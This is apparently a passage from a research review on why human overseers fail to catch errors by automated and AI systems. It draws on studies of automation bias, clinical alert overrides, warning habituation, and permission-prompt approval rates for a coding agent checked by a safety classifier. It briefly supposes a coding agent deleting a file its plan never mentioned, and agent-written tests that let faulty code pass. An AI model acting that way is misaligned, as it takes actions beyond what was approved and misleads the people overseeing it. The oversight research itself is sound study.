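A reader might still learn from experience that a particular assistant is unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students, who answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. It was always right, right half the time or always wrong in the first four conversations, and always disagreed with the student in the fifth.

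When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that had always been right persuaded them in the fifth conversation 95% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong did so 61% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. These rates are high partly because the fifth question was the one the student felt least sure about. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

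A third experiment, with 420 students, made persuasion harder. The assistant argued for the wrong answer to a final question that the student had already answered correctly with about 95% confidence. Half the students had a conversation with the assistant, and half saw only a one-line message giving the supposed correct answer. The table shows how often students gave up their correct answer.

| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
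|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line message, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line message, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Overall, conversations changed 42% of answers, and one-line messages changed 17%. This is some of the best evidence that the text around a wrong answer matters, as well as the answer itself. A conversation includes arguments and replies to objections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of polish. The model was also trying to persuade, whereas an ordinary assistant usually isn't.

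Students did have some ability to detect falsehood. Their first conversation was about a question they felt sure of, and in it the assistant changed their minds 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood (pooling the first two experiments). On the questions they were least sure of, the assistant was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth. People seem to detect errors in fluent text by noticing conflicts with what they already know, which helps them least on the questions where they most need advice.

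Even without feedback, students whose assistant was always wrong rated it as wrong more often than students with the reliable one did, but they were just as likely to follow it. Part of the problem may therefore come after students begin to doubt the assistant, when they have to weigh that vague doubt against a specific, well-argued answer.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces a person's own intuition and deliberation. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands a limited task to a tool, such as a calculator, but continues to reason. In their view, automation bias concerns specific errors, while surrender is a broader disposition to let the system do the thinking.

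They tested the idea with seven problems in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball, but the answer is 5. Participants could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short rationale.

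In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without access to AI got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the AI was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on a little over half the problems. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. They were also more confident than people without access (77% against 65%), although about half of the advice was wrong.

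The 79.8% figure overstates the harm, because more than half of the answers were wrong even without AI, and many people who "surrendered" to the tempting answer would have thought of it themselves. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. People consulted the AI on only about 53% of the problems where it was wrong. Assuming that its presence made no difference when they didn't consult it, accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points when they did, which is still a large effect. But these are measurements of answers and confidence, so they don't show whether people stopped thinking or thought about the rationale and found it convincing.

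In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and rejected correct advice less often (7.8% against 12.4%). If a rejection counts as detecting an error, d′ rose from about 0.3 to about 1.2. The combination therefore made people better at telling good advice from bad, rather than more suspicious of all advice. No participants received only the incentives or only the feedback, but the results of Jones and colleagues suggest that feedback accounted for much of the improvement.

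Money and feedback did not remove the effect. People given both got 64.2% right without AI and 45.5% right when the AI was wrong.

Shaw and Nave expect surrender to be more likely when an AI's output is fluent and confident. That is plausible, but they did not vary how fluently the advice was written, only whether it was correct, how much time people had and what rewards they were offered.

### Whether harder-to-read output makes people think

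If ease makes people accept things, difficulty might make them think. Adam Alter and colleagues reported this effect in 2007. They gave the three-question Cognitive Reflection Test to 40 Princeton students, half of them in a hard-to-read font. The average score was 2.45 with the difficult font and 1.90 with the normal one. Alter and colleagues believed that students mistook the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problems and so thought more carefully.

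*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it. Only the original experiment found a significant benefit from the hard-to-read font. Across all 7,367 people, the average score was 1.43 with the normal font and 1.42 with the hard-to-read one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers with the hard-to-read font to 0.05 more. About 70% of these people came from a single online experiment, but an analysis that weighted all 17 experiments equally also found no effect.

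Meyer and colleagues also worked out that the 2007 result probably came from an unlucky draw of students for the normal-font group. The whole difference between the groups came from one question, about machines making widgets, which 16 of 20 students solved with the difficult font and only 4 of 20 with the normal one. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. If half of the normal-font group had solved it too, the difference would have been well within chance (p = 0.36).

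Meyer and colleagues found no benefit from the difficult font among Yale students, people with high scores on an intelligence test, or the 2,145 people who solved all three problems after a hint, although defenders of the effect suggested that it might exist only among people able to solve the problems. The font slowed people down slightly, from about 50 seconds to 53. If it had also made the problems seem harder, one would expect people to be less confident in their answers, but earlier experiments by Thompson and colleagues had found no fall in confidence.

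Alter and colleagues also reported a benefit for syllogisms, which are short exercises in deduction. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), a large replication project, repeated that experiment. The difference was 0.64 standard deviations in the original and −0.03 in the replication, according to FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. By contrast, *A hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect in a large sample* (Korn, Ries and colleagues, 2017) found that a difficult font made people's choices depend less on how a problem was worded, though it also reports tests with no reliable effect. Meyer and colleagues thought difficult fonts might help people remember what they read, which is different from helping them reason about it.

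People still repeat the original claim despite the failed replications. In *The study that just won't die* (2025), Collins quotes a recent Harvard Business Review article that recommends a harder-to-read font in AI transcription tools so that people will find more errors. He traces the advice back to the 2007 experiments. The failed replications remove the main reason to expect a difficult font to help, but they don't prove it would be useless, because looking for mistakes in a transcript is a different task from solving a puzzle.

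Thompson's research suggests why the font makes so little difference. The feeling of rightness depends on how easily an answer comes to mind, and "10 cents" comes to mind at once in any typeface. A blurred AI answer would be harder to read, but it would still give the reader a complete answer without having to work it out. Reber and Schwarz's result is compatible with this. Poor legibility may make every statement seem slightly less true, but that only raises the reader's threshold for accepting any statement. It would help an overseer only if it made false statements seem less true than true ones.

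Designers who want people to check AI output therefore need friction (a step that deliberately takes up the user's time or thought) that makes users reason about the content. Asking a reader to work out the ball's price before seeing the AI's answer does this, while grey text or a five-second delay does not. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with no experiment on users, similarly distinguishes cluttered or slow interfaces, which use up attention for no benefit, from disagreements that the user has to resolve. In an experiment that MIT Sloan describes, highlighting parts of AI-generated text, and parts of the prompt that the output had left out, led people to check the text more carefully. Such highlights show the reader where to look, which a change of font cannot do. The failure of awkward fonts doesn't show that more demanding friction works,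 so that needs separate evidence.

### Fluent text and smooth interfaces

People sometimes call both fluent text and smooth interfaces "frictionless", but the two hide different things. Fluent text makes it hard to tell whether a claim is true, while a smooth interface hides what the system did, including its steps and the handovers between components. The Royal Majesty's console, for example, produced no prose but hid the switch from GPS to dead reckoning. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes seamless, frictionless experiences as a long-standing goal of designers, and that goal is older than language models.

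Nearly all the experiments above are about text or the availability of an answer. Marcoccia and colleagues come closest to testing an interface. In one of their experiments people had to request the AI's answer, and in another it appeared automatically. Without incentives, people declined to answer 2% of the questions when they had to request the AI's answer and 1% when they didn't. With incentives, the figures were 8% and 7%. This compares separate experiments and concerns a single click, but it gives little reason to think that a small extra step would restore people's caution.

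An overseer who doubts a fluent claim can check it against other evidence, but cannot doubt a step the system never displays. Overseers therefore need seamful design, which shows a system's limits, gaps and handovers.

Overseers of AI agents often have to judge fluent text in place of actions they may never see. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A developer could read such a plan slowly, reason about every line, find nothing wrong, and still miss the agent deleting a file that the plan never mentioned.

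## Why people follow wrong recommendations they could check

People also follow wrong advice when the evidence against it is on their screen. These commission errors are in one way more puzzling than missed faults, because the advice itself draws people's attention when a check is needed.

### Accurate gauges and a false fire warning

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published the experiment in which students with a monitoring aid missed more unannounced events. The experiment also tested whether students would follow wrong advice. Eighty students kept a target centred with a joystick while they watched four gauges and a map. For half of them, a computer announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told these students that the computer was not always accurate but the gauges and map were. Six times, the computer gave an instruction that the gauges or map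 contradicted. Skitka reports that students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. Only one student followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six.

Students guessed that the computer's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so too much faith in the computer doesn't explain this. Someone who expects nearly one instruction in five to be wrong has good reason to check a gauge. But students who felt that the computer let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and map made more commission errors, so some may have thought of checking as the computer's job. The students were also taking part for course credit and had little to lose. The computer did help them overall. They responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it.

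Pilots of highly computerised aircraft made the same kind of error in a flight simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, *Automation Bias* (1998). According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the experimenters reminded the pilots before the flight that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the alerting system falsely announced one, virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

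Checking the other indicators would have delayed the shutdown only briefly. An untreated engine fire is far worse than a needless shutdown, which might justify acting on weak evidence, but the pilots themselves didn't think so when they had time to consider it. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, so some may have sincerely believed that they had checked.

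The researchers held some pilots accountable for their performance to make them more careful, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors. However, the researchers noticed this pattern only after the experiment, and it may just mean that careful pilots tend to feel accountable.

### Not looking, not taking in, and discounting

A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine because of a false warning may not have looked at the other indicators, may have looked without taking them in, or may have read them correctly but trusted the warning more. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tried to distinguish these three causes of commission errors. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a part failed, an automated aid named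 the cause, and the student ordered a repair. The readings that could confirm or refute the diagnosis stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, so the experimenters knew which readings each student had opened.

The students had hours of training, and the experimenters warned them to check each diagnosis. In the first experiment, the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

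Eleven of the 18 students had opened every reading they needed, and these plainly contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

In the second experiment, with 88 students, the experimenters stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, then asked what the readings had shown.

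| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 18 of 42 | 11 of 88 |
| Had not opened every necessary reading | 7 | 6 |
| Had opened them all but could not report them correctly | 11 (recall not tested) | 4 |
| Had opened them all, reported them correctly and still followed the aid | – | 1 |

Three of the four students with faulty recall reported a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the display had shown a much lower flow. Only one student clearly saw the contrary evidence and discounted it, and he couldn't clearly explain why.

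These numbers are small, and the recall test can't fully separate the routes. A student who noticed the low flow, dismissed it and then misremembered it would give the same answers as one who never took it in, and the pilots' false memories suggest this can happen. The steady pace of the students who missed the error in the first experiment is better evidence of inattention, because it doesn't depend on memory.

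Students who had already seen the aid fail were much less likely to follow a later wrong diagnosis. In the second experiment, the aid gave half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of these 44 followed the later one, compared with 9 of the other 44. Whether the aid had given 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the final failure made no significant difference.

People follow wrong recommendations for different reasons, which call for different remedies. A rule that people must open the relevant display may help those who don't look, but not those who look without taking in what they see. Making them write the reading down might help, although Bainbridge observed that people can also do that without paying attention. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the word "over-reliance" makes these differences easy to miss and leads organisations to favour training and new procedures,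 which don't address all of the causes.

Skitka tested several remedies in a later experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the computer's instructions made no difference to commission errors, and neither did having a second crew member help to monitor. Students with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong instructions. The average was 3.31 for those told in training that they must verify, a difference that could be due to chance, and 2.59 for those who also learned about omission and commission errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Teaching students about these errors did reduce it in this experiment, but those who had just learned about them still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

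### Wrong advice and missing advice

Wrong advice seems to do more harm than missing advice. In Skitka's study, students made errors on 65% of the events where the computer gave a wrong instruction and 41% of those where it failed to give one when it should have. The comparison is rough because the two sets of events were different.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) made a closer comparison with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read real hospital cases of acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of them. Each condition has its own treatment. Each clinician assessed three cases alone, then six with an AI that estimated how likely each condition was. The AI showed about half of the clinicians all its predictions.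 For the others, it withheld the wrong ones and displayed a message that it "defers to you".

For the conditions that the AI got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time when working alone and 50% of the time when they saw the AI's prediction. Withholding the prediction raised their accuracy above 50%, but not back to 62%.

But clinicians who saw the message left more conditions untreated than they did when working alone, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. They may have taken the withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though each of them had ticked a box to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". For these patients, undertreatment may be more dangerous than overtreatment. The experiment also made the method's task easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers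 used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong.

It may also matter whether an aid recommends an action or only diagnoses the problem. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots whose aircraft were icing up. One aid only identified the kind of icing, while another also recommended what to do. With either aid, pilots made better decisions than with no aid when the advice was right, and worse decisions when it was wrong. The drop was larger with the aid that recommended an action. In the life-support simulation, however, students followed the wrong diagnosis at similar rates whether the aid only diagnosed the fault (43%), also listed the necessary actions (50%) or also carried them out (36%). With 14 students in each group, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

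### How often doctors follow wrong advice

Estimates of how often doctors follow wrong advice vary widely, and some of the highest come from a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

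| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these ratings wrong. The figures compare radiologists' accuracy when the suggestions were right with their accuracy when they were wrong, so part of each gap comes from the help that right suggestions gave. The researchers also made up the suggestions, and in practice radiologists might soon stop trusting a product that was wrong 12 times in 40.

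*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. One group's recommendations had no errors, while the other group's had deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

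The doctors with flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors didn't affect the other three cases, the gap on the cases with flawed recommendations was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors did worse than they would have alone. Jabbour and colleagues made that comparison and found a loss of 12 points.

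*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports data that show how much the rate depends on what researchers count. In a crossover trial, pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with an AI's help, and the researchers compared these with the diagnoses they made without it. The AI was wrong in 120 of the cases. In 93 of these, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one, but 81 of those pathologists had also been wrong without the AI. Only 12 diagnoses went from right to wrong. Since at most 39 of the 120 were right without the AI, the same trial yields four very different rates:

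| What is counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Final diagnoses that matched the AI, out of 120 wrong predictions | 77.5% |
| Diagnoses that went from right to wrong, out of 120 wrong predictions | 10% |
| The same 12 diagnoses, out of those that were right without the AI | about 31% or more |
| The same 12 diagnoses, out of all 5,264 | 0.2% |

The 31% figure best measures how readily experts give up a correct judgement when the advice is wrong. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software would care more about the 0.2% and the 477 diagnoses that went from wrong to right. The 7% that Aubreville found among pathology experts is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it too is a poor measure of how experts respond when the AI is wrong. In that experiment, AI advice overturned 38 correct judgements and corrected 29 wrong ones.

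Advice can also influence people without recommending anything. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), one version of the AI only listed treatment plans to consider. When its advice was poor, clinicians chose one of the plans it mentioned 17.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% for clinicians without AI, so most of the difference must come from the list.

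*Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

People may follow a machine's wrong advice largely because it is advice, rather than because it comes from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whether or not it had that label. Software could still make the problem more common, since it can offer advice on every case and is usually right.

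### Why explanations often fail

Explanations of what an AI's advice is based on often fail to reduce overreliance, as Bansal and colleagues pointed out in 2021, and later medical evidence supports this. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which a systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. The 2026 review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

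An explanation usually gives reasons for the AI's answer and comes from the same system, so it isn't independent evidence. A coloured patch on a chest X-ray may show where the software detected signs of pneumonia, but the doctor still has to judge whether the software is right. The explanation can also make the answer more convincing, as longer explanations did for readers in a study by Steyvers and colleagues.

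Vasconcelos and colleagues replied in 2023 that explanations do help when they make checking easier. Suppose the system in the earlier example of when a check is worth the effort erred 1% of the time. A check would take 1 unit of effort and prevent an average loss of only 0.8 units, so the overseer would skip it. If an explanation points to the exact line of a laboratory report that settles the matter, and this cuts the effort to 0.2 units, the check becomes worthwhile. But if the explanation is so persuasive that the overseer now puts the error rate at 0.2%, the check seems to prevent a loss of only 0.16 units, and they skip it again.

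The life-support simulation partly supports this argument. When a diagnosis took two readings to check, students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps. This fell to 93.1% for diagnoses that needed three or four readings, and to 91.1% for those that also required the student to adjust the system and watch what happened. But most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the first experiment had opened every reading they needed, so making the readings quicker to open would not have helped them.

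A newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a quick warning about doubtful advice. The 72 doctors, all trained in AI, received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average from three language models of different families. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

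The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the lights. The lights marked which cases doctors should examine more closely, which a general warning can't do. They may work less well in practice, because other models might detect an error that a researcher has planted more easily than a mistake that language models tend to share.

### Substitute checks on code

Programmers who supervise AI agents also have to decide how much checking is worth the time. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, held in July and August 2025. Most rarely watched an agent while it worked and relied on reviewing the result. Some read all of the code, including one who approved every line because colleagues would make decisions that depended on knowing exactly how it worked. But agents produce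 a lot of code, and several developers found it harder to understand than their own, so many replaced part of the review with something easier.

Some developers reviewed the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others skimmed the agent's summary of its changes or the names of the functions it had written. Many ran tests and took a pass as proof the code was correct. One developer argued that if tests captured the requirements completely, nobody would need to look at the code.

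Tests are the best of these substitutes because they run the code, whereas a plan or a summary only describes it. How much a pass proves depends on how many faulty changes the tests catch. Suppose one in ten of an agent's changes is faulty and correct changes always pass. If the tests catch 70% of faulty changes, about 3% of passing changes are still faulty. If the agent also wrote the tests and misunderstood the request in both the code and the tests, they might catch only 20%, and about 8% of passing changes would be faulty.

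Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these substitutes as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That is fair for prototypes that nobody will rely on, and one developer was happy to let an agent "run wild" on them. For other software, whether it is fair depends on how many faults get through, which interviews can't measure. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' company, and they mostly gave agents small tasks. Longer tasks would leave more to review and make substitutes more tempting.

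Developers depended most on the agent when they didn't know the subject. One had to trust an agent's use of a software library they had never used. Another released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." A third gave two agents the same prompt and was more confident when their answers were similar. That can be a useful check for someone who can't judge the code, provided the two agents don't tend to make the same mistakes.

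## Why repeated alerts and approval prompts stop being read

Someone reviewing an AI agent's finished work has to decide when to look closely, whereas an alert or approval prompt tells people when to look by interrupting them and requiring a response. Hospital software warns doctors about risky prescriptions, browsers warn people about dangerous websites, and coding agents ask permission before running commands. Most of these interruptions are about something harmless, and people who see many of them tend to stop reading them.

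People stop reading repeated alerts and approval prompts partly because of habituation, the weakening of a response to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. *Investigation the role of contrast on habituation and sensitisation effects* excludes tiredness of the senses or muscles from its definition of habituation. The usual names for the problem in medicine and computing, "alert fatigue" and "approval fatigue", are therefore a little misleading, since a well-rested person can have it too. People also learn that a signal is usually wrong. Someone whose smoke alarm goes off whenever they make toast has good reason not to run outside. Changing how a warning looks might slow habituation, but it won't reduce false alarms.

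### Why most alarms are false

Even a good alarm gives mostly false alerts if the danger is rare enough. Suppose one event in 1,000 is dangerous, and an alarm catches 95% of dangerous events but also goes off for 5% of safe ones. Among 100,000 events, 100 are dangerous, and the alarm catches 95 of them. It also goes off for 4,995 of the 99,900 safe events. That makes about 53 false alerts for each true one, so an alert has only a 1.9% chance of being right.

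| Type of alarm | True alarms per 100,000 events | False alarms | False alarms for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95% of dangers, 5% false-alarm rate | 95 | 4,995 | 53 |
| Catches every danger, 5% false-alarm rate | 100 | 4,995 | 50 |
| Catches 95% of dangers, 0.5% false-alarm rate | 95 | 500 | 5 |
| Approval prompt before every action | 100 | 99,900 | 999 |

An alarm multiplies the odds that an action is dangerous by its hit rate divided by its false-alarm rate. With a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it multiplies them by 19, which raises odds of 1:999 to about 1:53. Catching every dangerous action would increase the multiplier only to 20, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would increase it to 190. A prompt that appears before every action multiplies the odds by 1, so it gives the overseer a chance to intervene but no evidence that this action is more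 dangerous than any other.

In the earlier example of when to check, a check was worthwhile if the chance of an error was above 1.25%. An alarm that is right 1.9% of the time is just worth checking by that standard. A prompt with a 0.1% chance of concerning something dangerous is not, unless the possible loss is more than 1,250 times the effort of a check. Deleting a company's database would be a loss that large, but a person has to read the prompt to learn what it would delete.

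### Alerts in hospitals

Electronic health records warn clinicians when a prescription might cause an allergic reaction or interact with another drug, and remind them about vaccines and tests. Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts, according to an earlier review cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). To find out why, Ancker and colleagues studied the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from 2010 to mid-2013, which contained about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted about 19% of reminders, and clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts.

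The researchers compared two explanations for why clinicians stop responding to alerts. If clinicians are overloaded, they should accept fewer alerts when they get more of them, and when more of the alerts contain nothing new. If they become desensitised, they should respond well to a new alert at first and less well over the following months.

The evidence favoured overload. Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder, which would lower an acceptance rate of 20% to 14%. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Of the six new reminders with enough data to follow over time, acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one. That reminder was for flu vaccination,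 and more patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere later in the season.

Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians may respond to alerts about as often as the alerts prove useful, a habit called probability matching. A person who did this with the invented alarm above would respond to about 2% of alarms. The alarm detects 95% of dangerous events, but unless the person could tell true alarms from false ones, the alarm and the person together would stop only about 2% of dangerous events.

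The evidence against desensitisation is weaker than the evidence for overload because it comes from only six reminders. These clinicians already received thousands of alerts a year, so they may have begun ignoring alerts in this format before the new reminders were introduced. In an earlier trial that Ancker and colleagues cite, however, doctors' response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

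High override rates have continued. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi Arabian hospitals, counted 4.4 million alerts, of which prescribers overrode 95%. For inpatients, the software produced more than three alerts for every drug ordered. In some of the studies that *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews, staff also ignored alarms from wearable monitors or deliberately switched them off.

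But doctors also override alerts they have read, so an override rate doesn't measure inattention. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts about 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, and found that only 7.3% were clinically relevant. An attentive doctor would have overridden the other 92.7%. Overriding an alert can also be a reasonable way to respond to it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* found that doctors most often overrode an alert about high blood pressure because they planned to measure the pressure again.

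Overriding a correct alert is more worrying. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* looked at alerts about drugs that can harm patients with weak kidneys. Reviewers checked 289 overrides and judged only 29.4% appropriate. Prescribers who had triggered more than 20 of these alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with 70% for those who had triggered fewer. Repetition could explain that gap, but so could a tendency to prescribe these drugs freely, which would produce both more alerts and more overrides.

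Doctors still act on some kinds of alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied an alert about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break those drugs down slowly. Doctors overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts, and the yearly rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024. It probably helps that the alert is based on the patient's own genetic result, which the doctor may not know. Even so, the override rate varied from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology.

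### Computer security warnings

Security researchers have found more direct evidence of habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues showed people computer warnings while scanning their brains. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped dramatically the second time a warning appeared and kept falling with further exposures. This alone doesn't prove that people were ignoring the warnings, since a familiar image may take less work to recognise. But in a field experiment in *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), people heeded permission warnings substantially less over three weeks. The decline was much slower for people whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

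This may explain why Ancker and colleagues saw no steady decline. If much of the drop comes by the second exposure, a clinician's average for the first month will already include it. Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another, so a person can be partly habituated to a warning they have never seen. In experiments reported in *The Fog of Warnings*, people who had got used to ordinary notifications responded less to security warnings. Making the warnings look or work differently reduced the effect.

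Still, people do heed some security warnings. More than a decade ago, Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* examined over 25 million warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious and fraudulent sites and a quarter of Chrome's. They clicked through a third of Firefox's warnings about connection security. People may heed these warnings partly because most people rarely see them and can easily do without the blocked page. A coding agent's prompts, by contrast, appear many times an hour and hold up work the user has asked for.

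### Permission prompts in a coding agent

For a long time, users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, had to approve commands and file changes by default. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that many users would instead start in "auto mode", in which an AI classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the company's evidence for the change.

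Users approved 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they weren't reading, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Their response to plans is more suggestive. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they are willing to say no when they have something to evaluate. But users can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and plans may be wrong more often than individual commands.

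A better test needs a command known to be dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. The classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic's totals are enough to work out how the testers' decisions and the classifier's overlapped.

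| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Using both would have stopped 89.6%, so the human check added almost nothing. The testers seemed less likely to block the commands that the classifier missed, where a human check was most needed. They blocked about 15% of the commands it caught but only 5% of those it missed, though the 5% figure is rough because there were only six such cases.

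The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The obvious explanation is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. The post about the study doesn't report how Anthropic chose when the planted command would appear, so testers who got through 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest, for instance by clicking faster.

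Repetition within a session explains only part of the failure. The share of testers who did not approve the command fell from 17% to 5%, but even early on about 83% approved it. If everyone had stayed as alert as the early group, the overall share not approving would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%. Testers may have brought a habit of approving from their ordinary work, or may not have cared much what happened in a test environment.

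### How far the results apply

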